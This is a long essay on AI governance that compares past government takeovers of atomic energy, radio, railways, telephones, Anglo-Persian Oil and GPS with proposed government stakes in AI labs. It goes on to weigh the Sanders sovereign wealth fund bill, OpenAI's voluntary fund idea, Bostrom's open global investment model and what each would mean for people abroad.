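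Britain tested its own atomic bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952 and its first successful hydrogen bomb in 1957. Congress relaxed the law on sharing military nuclear information on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed a military cooperation agreement the next day. U.S. law still lets the president share such information only with allies that make "substantial and material contributions to the mutual defense and security". To receive weapon designs, an ally must also have made substantial progress on weapons of its own. Britain regained its partnership after twelve years because it had shown that it could build the weapons without American help, which few countries could afford to do.

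#### The Baruch Plan

For a few months in 1946 the United States also offered to hand atomic energy over to an international body. The plan began with a report by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who later ran the American atomic programme. They proposed an authority that would own the world's uranium mines and dangerous atomic plants and license the safer ones. It would also do its own research because, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the report, a body devoted only to enforcement would not have known enough to recognise a threat.

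Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

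Baruch's additions made the plan easier to reject, but a more generous offer would probably have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet Union, later said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and didn't expect Truman to give up his. American officials were asking the Soviet Union to accept inspections while only the United States had the weapon and knew how to make more.

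#### How private companies came in

The 1946 act put a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge. The commission owned all the uranium and plutonium pure enough for bombs or concentrated reactor fuel, and all the plants that could make it in quantity. The act also cancelled patents on inventions useful only for making the material or weapons. Anyone who already owned some of the material or held one of these patents was entitled to compensation. These powers were drastic, but the government had very little to seize because it had paid for nearly everything it now owned.

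The Atomic Energy Commission kept the Army's system of hiring companies to operate its plants. Buck (1983) writes in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* that the government had previously used this system only in national emergencies. Congress had wanted atomic energy to raise living standards as well as defend the country, but for two decades the commission spent most of its money on weapons. It did not split its budget about equally between military and peaceful work until 1966.

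The US government has always kept control of nuclear weapons and the material for them, but in 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors. The companies had to lease their fuel from the government until the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act of 1964, and owning it became compulsory only in 1973. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened in 1957 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, with a reactor based on the Navy's submarine engines. In December 1963 a New Jersey electricity company became the first to order a nuclear plant on purely economic grounds, without government help.

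Aschenbrenner expects private companies to take up the civilian uses of superintelligence "once the initial peril has passed". The peril of atomic weapons had not passed in 1954, when American officials were promoting commercial atomic energy. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and a hydrogen device in 1953. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation*, officials had first restricted commercial atomic energy because of the Cold War, and they now promoted it because they feared that the Soviet Union would win friends by offering reactors to countries that the United States had refused. This is mildly encouraging for people abroad, because it suggests that a government may share a dangerous technology earlier if a rival is also willing to share it.

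#### What foreigners received

The 1946 act banned exports of bomb material but still allowed exports of radioactive by-products, which the commission sent to foreign scientists from 1947 for medicine and research. President Eisenhower offered to share much more in his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful purposes.

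The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957, but it never became the large fuel bank that Eisenhower had described. The United States gave most of its help directly to other governments, as research reactors, fuel and training. One of the reactors, Africa's first, went to Léopoldville (now Kinshasa) in 1959. The Congo had supplied much of the uranium for the first bombs, but the reactor it received was for research and training and was far too small to power a city.

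The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, turned this exchange into a general rule. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries able to help them agreed to do so, with particular regard for poorer regions. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, which would end the inequality of power. The treaty didn't specify how much help countries had to give or when disarmament had to happen.

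South Korea shows how much a poor country could gain. It was one of the world's poorest countries when it signed an atomic cooperation agreement with the United States in 1956. It received an American research reactor, opened its first nuclear power station in 1978 and later sold reactors abroad. OGN News now lists it among the five countries that together have more than two-thirds of the world's nuclear generating capacity.

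Africa has received far less. It has almost a fifth of the world's people but only one nuclear power station, Koeberg in South Africa. Koeberg has two of the 413 reactors that Foro Nuclear's *Nuclear power around the world* counted at the end of 2025. Nigeria has a small research reactor that China built, but no nuclear power. More than 500 million Africans have no electricity, according to IntelliNews' *More than 20 African countries exploring potential of nuclear energy*.

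Cost and infrastructure probably mattered more than the treaty. A nuclear power station costs billions of dollars and needs a large, reliable electricity grid, so most African governments couldn't have built one even if every design had been free. Cheaper uses of the technology spread somewhat further. With the IAEA's help, for example, Zanzibar eradicated the tsetse fly in the 1990s by releasing millions of males sterilised with radiation. But in 2022 about 20 African countries still had no radiotherapy machine for treating cancer. A legal right to a technology is worth much less to a country that can't afford the equipment, and the same would be true of a right to run an AI model in a country that lacks the chips.

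Sharing also helped spread the bomb, as its opponents had feared. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a research reactor from Canada that used heavy water from the United States. Suppliers then tightened their export rules for everyone. India and Pakistan, which are much poorer than most countries with nuclear power, have not joined the treaty, so its bargain didn't keep them from getting the bomb. They built up their nuclear industries largely outside it.

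### Radio

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, its Navy took over the radio stations it needed and closed others. A 1912 law allowed the president to do this in wartime if he compensated the owners. Radio mattered to the military because it was the only way to reach a ship beyond the horizon. The Navy also had a commercial worry, because the main American radio company was a subsidiary of the British Marconi company and Britain already dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables.

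*Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (Howeth, 1963) describes how Josephus Daniels, the Navy secretary, tried to keep radio under Navy control after the First World War. A bill to let the Navy buy the commercial stations had stalled in a congressional committee. Daniels bought most of the coastal stations anyway, citing the needs of the war, and believed that possession was "nine-tenths of the law". When he returned to the committee in December 1918, a congressman accused him of spending public money on something its members had refused to approve.

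The committee unanimously shelved the bill Daniels backed in January 1919. The Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won both houses of Congress, and radio companies and many engineers had lobbied against him. On 1 March 1920 the government returned the stations that were still privately owned to their owners. It kept the coastal stations it had bought, but it had no monopoly.

#### Keeping a transmitter out of British hands

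The Navy then found another way to get much of what it wanted. General Electric owned the Alexanderson alternator, the best transmitter for sending messages across an ocean. In early 1919 British Marconi offered about $3 million for 24 of them, and later another $1 million towards development costs, in return for exclusive use. Howeth (1963), in *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America*, reports that two naval officers, William Bullard and Stanford Hooper, met General Electric's directors in New York that April. They argued that the sale would give Britain a monopoly on world communications and appealed to the directors' patriotism.

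The directors gave up the sale, although they had spent more than $1 million on the alternator and had no other large buyer. Bullard had told one of them that President Wilson was personally concerned. That may well be true, but people began to ask publicly about Wilson's role only in 1929, when both men were dead, and Howeth found no record of Bullard's instructions. Similarly, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after the government asked it to, and no order is known.

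General Electric solved its problem by entering the radio business itself. It bought out the British shareholders of American Marconi, who sold partly because they feared that Congress would ban foreign control of radio. In October 1919 it founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) to take over American Marconi. RCA's charter required every director to be an American citizen and barred foreigners from voting more than 20% of the shares. The directors invited the government to send a naval officer to their meetings, and Wilson approved Bullard.

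The Navy had offered to ask Congress for an official monopoly, but Daniels hesitated and General Electric formed RCA without one. RCA's patents still gave it a near-monopoly of American long-distance radio. The government had brought the industry under American ownership without holding shares in RCA or giving it orders.

Foreigners could still use the radio service after RCA took over. RCA agreed before the end of 1919 to exchange messages with British Marconi, and soon opened links to Norway and Japan. A merchant in Oslo could send a radio telegram to New York at least as easily as before. British investors were paid for their shares, but they lost control of the company and any hope of buying the transmitter.

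### Railways and telephones

President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917, when freight for the war in Europe was blocking the lines to the eastern ports. Congress had given him that power in 1916, whereas Truman had no authority to seize the steel mills when he did so in 1952. The railway companies kept their property and received a guaranteed rent based on their earnings before the takeover. A federal agency ran the trains as one system, so it could send freight by the quickest route regardless of which company owned the track.

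Railway unions wanted federal control to become permanent, but Congress returned the railways to their owners on 1 March 1920, the same day the radio stations went back. Federal control had cost taxpayers more than $1 billion because the rent and running costs exceeded the railways' revenue.

The telephone takeover was shorter still. A threatened strike by telegraph workers in July 1918 led Congress to let Wilson take over the telephone and telegraph systems, and the Post Office ran both from 1 August. The telephone companies' own managers stayed in their jobs. The Post Office approved higher charges, which made government control unpopular with customers. The companies got their networks back after a year of government control.

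These takeovers were emergency measures to keep existing services running, and they depended on the companies' staff. The companies also had owners who wanted their property back and customers who could compare government service with what they had before. Nobody outside the government had a similar claim to the atomic plants after 1945. This may explain the different outcomes just as well as the bomb's greater danger does.

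### Anglo-Persian Oil

In 1914 the Royal Navy was switching its ships from coal to oil, so Britain wanted a secure supply. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company had found a large field in Persia, now Iran, but was short of money. In June, seven weeks before the First World War began, navy minister Winston Churchill asked the House of Commons for £2.2 million to buy most of the company's shares. He also wanted a contract for oil.

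Churchill gave economic as well as military reasons for the purchase. According to Papers Past's *Persian Oilfields*, he told the Commons that it would stop Shell from taking over its rival Anglo-Persian and would help the government control the price of fuel. Henry (2021), in *Petroleum Politics and Persuasion*, uses company and government records to show that Anglo-Persian's managing director, Charles Greenway, had already won over officials by linking his need for capital to their worries about strategy and diplomacy. AI executives who ask the US government for help against China are making a similar argument.

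The government could appoint two directors with a veto. The Auckland Star's *Oil for the Navy* (1914) reported the government's promise to use the veto only in the national interest. The government left commercial decisions to the managers. It received dividends as well as fuel, and stayed the largest shareholder for more than half a century. In 1987 it sold most of its remaining shares in the company, which had long been called BP.

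The oil was in Persia, but Persians had no part in the decision. A concession signed in 1901 entitled their government to 16% of the profits, which the company reduced by selling oil cheaply to the Royal Navy. In 1950 the company paid about £16 million to Iran and about £50 million in tax to Britain. Iran nationalised its oil industry the next year. The British and American intelligence services helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister in 1953. A group of foreign companies, in which BP had the largest share, then resumed production and split the profits equally with Iran.

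Anglo-Persian's history gives foreigners little reason to hope that a government shareholder will treat them more fairly than a private one. Britain's stake gave it a reason to defend the company against the country where it operated. The case is weaker evidence of whether Washington would buy into an AI lab to secure its supply of AI, because Anglo-Persian needed the government's money and the leading labs can raise theirs from private investors.

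### GPS

The US military designed and paid for the Global Positioning System (GPS) from the start, so the government did not have to take it over from anyone. The Pentagon approved the system in 1973, and the first satellite went up in 1978. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and a receiver works out where it is by comparing signals from at least four of them. The military needed this for bombers and submarines, but it was also useful to anyone who used a map.

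In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people. President Reagan then promised that civilian aircraft of all countries could use GPS free of charge once it was ready. But for years the military deliberately blurred the public signal, so civilian positions could be off by about 100 metres, while American forces used an accurate, encrypted signal. This division was much like Anthropic's between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. President Clinton ended the blurring in May 2000. Farmers in Brazil and taxi drivers in Lagos have had the better signal ever since, and private companies everywhere sell the receivers and maps.

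GPS is the most generous of these cases, but sharing it cost little because a satellite broadcast costs the same whether ten people receive it or a billion. An AI lab, by contrast, needs more computing capacity for every extra user. The public signal also gave foreigners no control over the satellites, and the United States can still jam it over a battlefield. The European Union and China already had access, but they wanted a guarantee, just as Britain did when it built its bomb. They therefore spent billions on their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou.

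### How the cases compare

| Technology | Trigger | Legal form | How long it lasted | What private companies got | What foreigners got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | War, then the Cold War | Government ownership, with companies running the plants | Reactors until 1954, fuel until 1964, weapons to this day | Power stations and their fuel | Almost nothing until the mid-1950s, then reactors and training for some |
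| Radio | War and fear of British control | Wartime control, and the purchase of many coastal stations | Almost three years | Their remaining stations, and RCA's near-monopoly | The right to send messages, but not control of the company |
| Railways | Blocked freight in wartime | Government operation for a guaranteed rent | A little over two years | All their property | Supplies for wartime allies |
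| Telephones | War and a threatened strike | Post Office control | One year | All their property | Little |
| Anglo-Persian Oil | The Royal Navy's need for fuel | Majority shareholding | 73 years, though not always as a majority | Day-to-day control throughout, and later the shares | A small share of the profits for Persia |
| GPS | Military navigation | Government ownership from the start | More than 50 years so far | The market for receivers and services | A free signal, but no control |

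The table leaves out the many technologies that governments never took over. The American armed forces relied on aircraft, transistors and computers as heavily as on radio, and mostly bought them from companies that stayed private. A fair sample would make a takeover look less likely than these six cases do.

### How AI differs

The government paid for the atomic bomb before any private investor had reason to, whereas private investors funded AI first. The Manhattan Project's share of the American economy would be roughly $300 billion today, about a third of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend. A government that took over the labs would have to compensate their shareholders or fight them, and the shareholders would press to get their companies back, as the owners of the railways did. In this respect, AI looks much more like railways or radio than atomic energy.

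AI also already has foreign users, and most consumer use of Claude is outside the United States. When Congress cut Britain off in 1946, nobody abroad was using American reactors, so the decision disrupted no existing services. Cutting off foreign AI users would reduce a lab's income and anger allies, which makes a long ban harder to sustain. But the possibility of a cutoff also gives Washington a threat it didn't have in 1946, because foreigners now have access to lose.

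Copying a model costs far less than copying an atomic industry. The Soviet Union needed spies, a crash programme and several huge plants to test a bomb, yet it ended the American monopoly in only four years. Open-weight AI models trail the best closed ones by months, so a takeover meant to preserve a lead would probably have less time to work than one did in 1946.

Several firms also lead AI development at once, whereas the bomb had a single American project and General Electric had the one transmitter that mattered most in 1919. If the Pentagon loses one AI supplier, it can turn to another, as it did after breaking with Anthropic. This competition makes a takeover less necessary for securing supply. It also makes a takeover more complicated, because officials would need to control at least three labs to stop any of them from racing ahead.

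The bomb is still the right comparison if officials come to believe that a lab is about to produce a decisive weapon and that they can't separate the weapon from the useful product. The history of atomic energy suggests that they would take full control, shut out even close allies, and keep control of the most dangerous part indefinitely. Congress opened atomic energy to private industry only in 1954, eight years after the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In AI, a delay that long could leave other countries further behind than Britain ever was in atomic energy.

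Without that belief, radio seems the closest match. It was an existing industry with private owners, foreign customers and great military importance. The US government took it over in an emergency, failed to get Congress to make the takeover permanent, and then settled for a private company under American control. The railways and telephones also suggest that government control would be temporary, while Anglo-Persian and GPS suggest that a government can secure what its armed forces need without running the whole industry. If a lab ended up like RCA, people in Lagos or Berlin could still buy its service, but American law or pressure would keep them from owning enough of the company to direct it.

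## Government stakes in AI companies and who would be paid

Since August 2025 the US government has acquired shares in about 40 companies. None of them is a leading AI lab, but President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI have all suggested that the American public should own part of the labs.

### The Intel precedent

In August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past ties to China. Days later he announced that Tan had agreed to give the government about 10% of the company, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Intel received $8.9 billion in return. Of this, $5.7 billion came from grants that the government had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026).

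The government's Intel stake was worth roughly $41 billion in October 2026, down from a peak of $61 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. It has gained about $32 billion, or $94 for each American, but no American has received any of that money. Intel stopped paying dividends in 2024, so the government would have to sell shares to get cash.

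The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. At U.S. Steel it has a "golden share", which lets it veto some of the company's decisions but pays no dividends. Congress approved the bank rescues of 2008, but it hasn't approved the recent deals, and analysts told Mint that the legal authority for many of them is untested.

### Sanders's plan for half of every large AI company

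In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. Any company that took in more than $200 million a year from AI would pay a one-off tax in newly issued shares, giving the fund half of the company. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million to the fund, halving every existing owner's percentage. If the company issued more shares later, it would owe the fund more shares too.

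The tax would also apply to companies that make AI chips, run large AI data centres or build advanced robots. Sanders estimates that the fund would hold nearly $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are worth about $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic account for only about $3 trillion of that. A company like Alphabet would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest of its business, a very short time when both use the same data centres. The companies would almost certainly sue, arguing that the tax is a seizure for which the Constitution entitles them to compensation.

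A seven-member commission would run the fund. The president would appoint the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would have to confirm them. The commission would vote the fund's shares and elect as many directors to each company's board as those votes allowed. With half the votes, it could block any measure that needed a majority of shareholders, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass such a measure. Its directors could put workers' welfare, public safety, competition or the environment ahead of profit.

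Companies would have to issue new shares of every class in proportion. Read literally, this requirement would include the special shares that let the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trustees choose directors. Those two bodies are supposed to serve humanity, but they would then have to share their main power with officials whose job is "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to a summary quoted in Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026).

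Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value on payments to Americans and on services such as health care and housing. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 per American if all of it went on payments.

### The voluntary version

OpenAI published a gentler proposal in April 2026. It suggested a public wealth fund that would invest in both frontier labs and other companies that use AI, and could pay the returns to American households (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Including companies that use AI makes sense because a fund that owned only labs would miss most of the gains if competition between labs passes them to customers, as has usually happened with innovations.

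In June Trump confirmed that his administration was considering stakes in AI companies, and said that "pieces could be given to the American public". Deutscher reports that officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for over a year, and that under their plan OpenAI would donate the shares. According to Moon, the *Financial Times* reported in July that the figure was 5% from each leading lab. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the shares to start investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

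Trump said that on economics he and Sanders "aren't that far apart", and they do agree on who should benefit. But a donated 5% stake would leave the labs' managers in charge, and a lab that gave it might hope to avoid a heavier tax later. Sanders would take 50% by law, along with board seats.

The 5% fund is reportedly modelled on Alaska's Permanent Fund. Alaska owns the land under its largest oilfield, and since 1977 it has put at least a quarter of its royalties from oil and other minerals into the Permanent Fund, which invests around the world. Nearly everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full year gets an annual cheque. Families can't plan around a fixed amount because the cheque varies. It was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the U.S. Senate bill.

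Alaska's fund differs from the AI proposals in two ways. It holds a wide mix of investments, so it would keep most of its value even if every oil company in the state went bankrupt. A fund made up of shares in three or four labs could lose most of its value in a year. Alaska also has a straightforward claim to the oil because it owns the ground. The United States' claim to the material labs use to train their models is much less obvious.

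### How shares, votes, dividends and taxes differ

A shareholder owns part of a company and usually gains if the company becomes more valuable. This doesn't guarantee any income, because directors decide whether to pay a dividend or spend the money on more data centres. Shareholders can vote on directors and major decisions, but a company can issue shares with many votes or none. A government can tax a company without owning shares, and directors can't refuse to pay the tax.

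The United States already has a much larger claim on the labs' future profits through tax than it would get from a 5% stake. If a lab made a taxable profit of $100 billion in the United States, it would owe $21 billion in federal corporate tax, at the 21% rate. A government with 5% of the shares would receive $3.95 billion if the directors paid out everything that was left, and nothing that year if they reinvested it all, though its shares might rise in value.

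Unlike a profits tax, shares can give the government something valuable before a company has made any profit. Their price reflects what investors expect the company to earn later. OpenAI, for example, took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. It therefore owes little or no profits tax, but 5% of its shares would be worth billions.

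Sanders's fund would struggle to pay out $350 billion a year from dividends alone. Because it would own half the shares, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year to all their shareholders. That is more than five times the 2025 profit of Alphabet, one of the most profitable companies in the world. The fund could sell shares instead, but the public would gradually lose its votes. Congress could also make up the difference from ordinary taxes, but Americans would then be funding their own payments.

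Sanders told the Associated Press that the public couldn't lose money, even if AI companies collapsed. He is right in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but a family that had come to rely on $4,000 a year could lose that income.

### What each person would get

When OpenAI raised money in March 2026, investors valued it at $852 billion. A five per cent stake would have been worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American and $5 for each person on Earth. In November it raised more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, which would make the same stake worth $62.5 billion.

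These amounts are the whole value of the stake, which the government could pay out only once, by selling everything. The last two columns show what the fund could pay each year at 5% of its value, the rate in Sanders's bill. Anthropic's value is the $1.5 trillion at which it sold shares to the public.

| What the fund holds | Total value | One-off value per American | One-off value per person worldwide | Yearly payment per American | Yearly payment per person worldwide |
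|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, March 2026 | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5.20 | $6.26 | $0.26 |
| 5% of OpenAI, November 2026 | $62.5 billion | $184 | $7.62 | $9.19 | $0.38 |
| 5% of OpenAI and of Anthropic | $137.5 billion | $404 | $16.77 | $20.22 | $0.84 |
| Sanders's fund, by his estimate | $7 trillion | $20,588 | $854 | $1,029 | $43 |

A 5% stake in OpenAI would pay each American about $9 a year, less than half the price of one month of ChatGPT Plus. For a 5% stake to pay each American $1,000 a year, the labs would have to be worth $136 trillion, more than the world economy now produces in a year. Someone who expects superintelligence might think that possible, but anyone else has reason to regard the 5% plan as mostly symbolic.

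### When the regulator is also a shareholder

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told CBS News that a government with stakes in companies is like a referee with a stake in the teams. If the government owned part of OpenAI but not Anthropic, it would gain by giving contracts to OpenAI and delaying Anthropic's models. Taking the same percentage of every leading lab would reduce this temptation, but officials would still have a reason to protect those labs from newcomers and foreign competitors.

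Equal stakes also wouldn't remove the conflict between profit and safety. Suppose officials want to delay a new OpenAI model, which would cut the company's value by 10%, or $125 billion. A fund with 5% would lose about $6 billion and a fund with 50% would lose more than $62 billion. Sanders partly deals with this by letting the fund's directors sacrifice profit for safety, and by making the commission publish its votes every quarter. But voters who receive an annual cheque may punish politicians who put it at risk.

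In November 2026 Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and then reinstated him, allegedly after intense lobbying by the White House. If the lobbying did bring Huang back, the government influenced one of the world's most valuable companies without owning any of it. Trump said afterwards that he had thought about a government stake in Nvidia and that it was "probably not too late", according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). The Commerce Department decides which of Nvidia's chips can go abroad, so if the government held shares, its export decisions would affect their value. CBS News reports that Trump also personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia stock, although the White House says that independent managers control his investments.

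The conflict of interest could help or hurt people abroad. A government that owned shares in the labs would lose money by banning exports, so it might be less willing to ban them. But it would also have a reason to fight foreign governments that tried to tax or regulate the labs, much as Britain defended Anglo-Persian Oil in Iran.

### Why only Americans?

According to the findings in Sanders's bill, AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and its wealth "must benefit humanity". But the payments go to "the American people", and the services are for every man, woman and child in the United States. OpenAI proposed a stake for "every citizen", and Trump spoke of a partnership with the American public.

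The usual defence is that a government answers to its own voters. Congress has no mandate to pay pensions in Brazil, and Brazilians couldn't remove a senator who broke a promise to them. Other countries treat their wealth the same way. Norway has saved $2.3 trillion from its oil and gas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*. It doesn't pay dividends to Nigerians, though they involuntarily helped raise the oil price and also live with the warmer climate. Americans would also bear some costs that foreigners wouldn't, such as higher electricity bills near data centres.

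This explains why Congress will probably put Americans first, but it doesn't show that Americans have a right to all of the money. Sanders's own reasoning counts against that. Norway's oil lies under Norwegian waters, but labs trained their models on books, code and photographs from all over the world. If contributing to that material earns people a share, a Kenyan novelist has as good a claim as an American one. That reasoning doesn't support equal shares either, since someone who has never written anything online contributed much less than a prolific blogger did.

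The argument from harm seems stronger to me than either of these.

If an American model replaced call centre workers in Manila and Ohio, only those in Ohio would get a cheque. The Philippines could tax AI services sold to local businesses, but it would collect nothing if the call centres' American clients stopped outsourcing and used the model themselves.

Congress could compromise by sending a small part of the money abroad. Giving up a tenth of Sanders's $350 billion would cost each American about $103 a year. It would provide about $44 each to the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, which is worth far more to them than $103 is to most Americans.

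### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. They took at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). The new Congress meets in January, and Sanders will have to reintroduce his bill because unfinished bills expire at the end of each Congress.

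In June, TAG24 gave the bill virtually no chance of passing. Its chances are better now but still poor. Trump could veto it, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds of each house they would need to override him. The party's new members also range from democratic socialists to moderates who won in states Trump carried, and many of the moderates may not want the government to own half of Nvidia.

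Under the voluntary plan, Trump could perhaps accept donated shares without asking Congress, as he did with Intel's, but the Constitution lets only Congress authorise payments from the Treasury. Households would therefore get a dividend only if Trump and the Democrats agreed on one. DeHaven expects the Democrats to start by investigating the stakes the government already has. By early December, the government had not announced a stake in any leading lab.

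The elections also affected what a stake would be worth. OpenAI had hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but investors had become more cautious, partly because they feared the new Congress would make data centres harder to build. At $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake was worth $7.5 billion less than it would have been at $1.4 trillion.

### Other governments' stakes

Other governments' stakes, such as Canada's in Cohere and the one India may take in Sarvam AI, are in much smaller companies. Canada's state-owned development bank invested in Cohere in September 2025, when the company was worth about $7 billion. Even a 10% stake would be worth only about $17 per Canadian. Such stakes are useful mainly as insurance in case the United States cuts off access to its AI.

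Richer governments can buy into the American labs. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined OpenAI's November funding round alongside Japan's SoftBank, according to Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* (2026). Singapore's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. Norway's fund invests only abroad and owns shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, so Norwegian pensioners already gain when American AI companies do.

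### Bostrom's open global investment model

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, thinks this kind of foreign ownership is the most practical way to share AGI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more ordinary companies build AGI and that people and governments everywhere can buy their shares. Rivals such as China could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country. The home government would still regulate the companies and could stop an unsafe release, but it would promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or make foreigners sell.

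The companies could sell different classes of shares. In Bostrom's example, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, but only citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI could buy shares with ten. Foreign shareholders would receive profits and some influence in proportion to what they bought. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 was a step towards this model, and OpenAI may follow in 2027.

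Bostrom prefers this to nationalisation partly because an American state project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction p of the population shares everything equally and the rest have nothing, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a project in which they all had an equal stake would have a coefficient of 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership around the world, which is slightly less unequal.

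He also thinks that property law is sturdier than any new institution, that investors would pay for the project, and that a Chinese official with shares in an American lab would have less reason to sabotage it. These arguments are better than the comparison of coefficients, which doesn't show who gains and who loses. A poor American would have a full share of a national project but almost no shares in a private company. A rich German would have many shares in the company but no share of the national project, and a Nigerian farmer would own nothing in either case.

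#### Poor people own few shares

Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks what realistic alternative would give them more. He suggests that governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf. If Nigeria bought $1 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offer price, it would own about 0.07% of the company. If Anthropic were later worth $100 trillion and had issued no more shares, the stake would be worth about $67 billion, or nearly $300 for each Nigerian.

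That would be an excellent return, but $1 billion is more than half of what Nigeria's federal government budgeted for health in 2025. A finance minister would struggle to justify spending it on shares in a company that might fail while a hospital has no electricity. Rich countries can take the same risk with their savings. So unless a donor bought the shares for poorer countries, the model would work best for people in rich countries, who need it least.

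Votes also give shareholders less control than they seem to, because the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trustees can choose most of their companies' directors. Many people own shares through index funds, and the fund managers normally cast the votes. Bostrom notes that three American managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies.

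#### The home state can still take the shares

Foreign investors would also have to trust the United States. Sanders's plan shows how much they could lose even if the government never seized a data centre by force. If MGX owned 1% of OpenAI, its stake would be worth $12.5 billion at the November valuation. After the tax it would own 0.5%, worth about $6.25 billion, and a fund for Americans would own the other half of its original stake. Norway's pensioners would also lose half of their stakes. Bostrom wants the government to rule out confiscatory taxes for this reason, but that promise would also protect billionaires from a tax that could help poor Americans.

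He suggests several ways to make expropriation harder. Treaties could protect foreign shareholders, and companies could keep some of their data centres and model weights abroad. Influential Americans who owned shares would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

His most unusual suggestion is a shared off switch. Each country in a group would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would shut down if too few messages arrived. With 30 countries and a minimum of 11 messages, at least 20 countries would have to stay silent to stop the machines. This would give foreign countries leverage, so Washington would be unlikely to accept it. A government that controlled the buildings might also be able to remove the switch before anyone used it.

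Even well-protected shares wouldn't guarantee foreign investors access to the AI, because an order like the one against Anthropic in June 2026 can cut off foreign users without affecting foreign shareholdings. Bostrom acknowledges that the United States might restrict sales in this way, and that rival countries might therefore build their own AGI even if they had invested heavily in an American one.

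## How people abroad would fare under company, national or shared control

Nick Bostrom concedes that under his plan for open global investment, foreign investors could own much of an American lab and still lose access to its models. Other benefits to people abroad depend on who controls the lab. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill compares regulated private companies, a project run by the US government alone, a project run by a coalition of democracies, and a global project led by the United Nations. He tentatively prefers the coalition because it seems more achievable to him than a UN project, and he thinks it would leave less power in one country's hands than a purely American one.

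| Arrangement | Who decides | What foreigners can bargain with | What they would probably receive | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several private labs | Executives, within the home state's law | Their custom, their investment and parts for chips | Paid access to nearly the best models, and dividends if they buy shares | Labs cut corners to beat each other, or the home state blocks sales |
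| One US project | American officials | Parts for chips, and a promise not to build a rival | Whatever officials think is safe or useful to sell | A president or a small group controls the only superintelligence |
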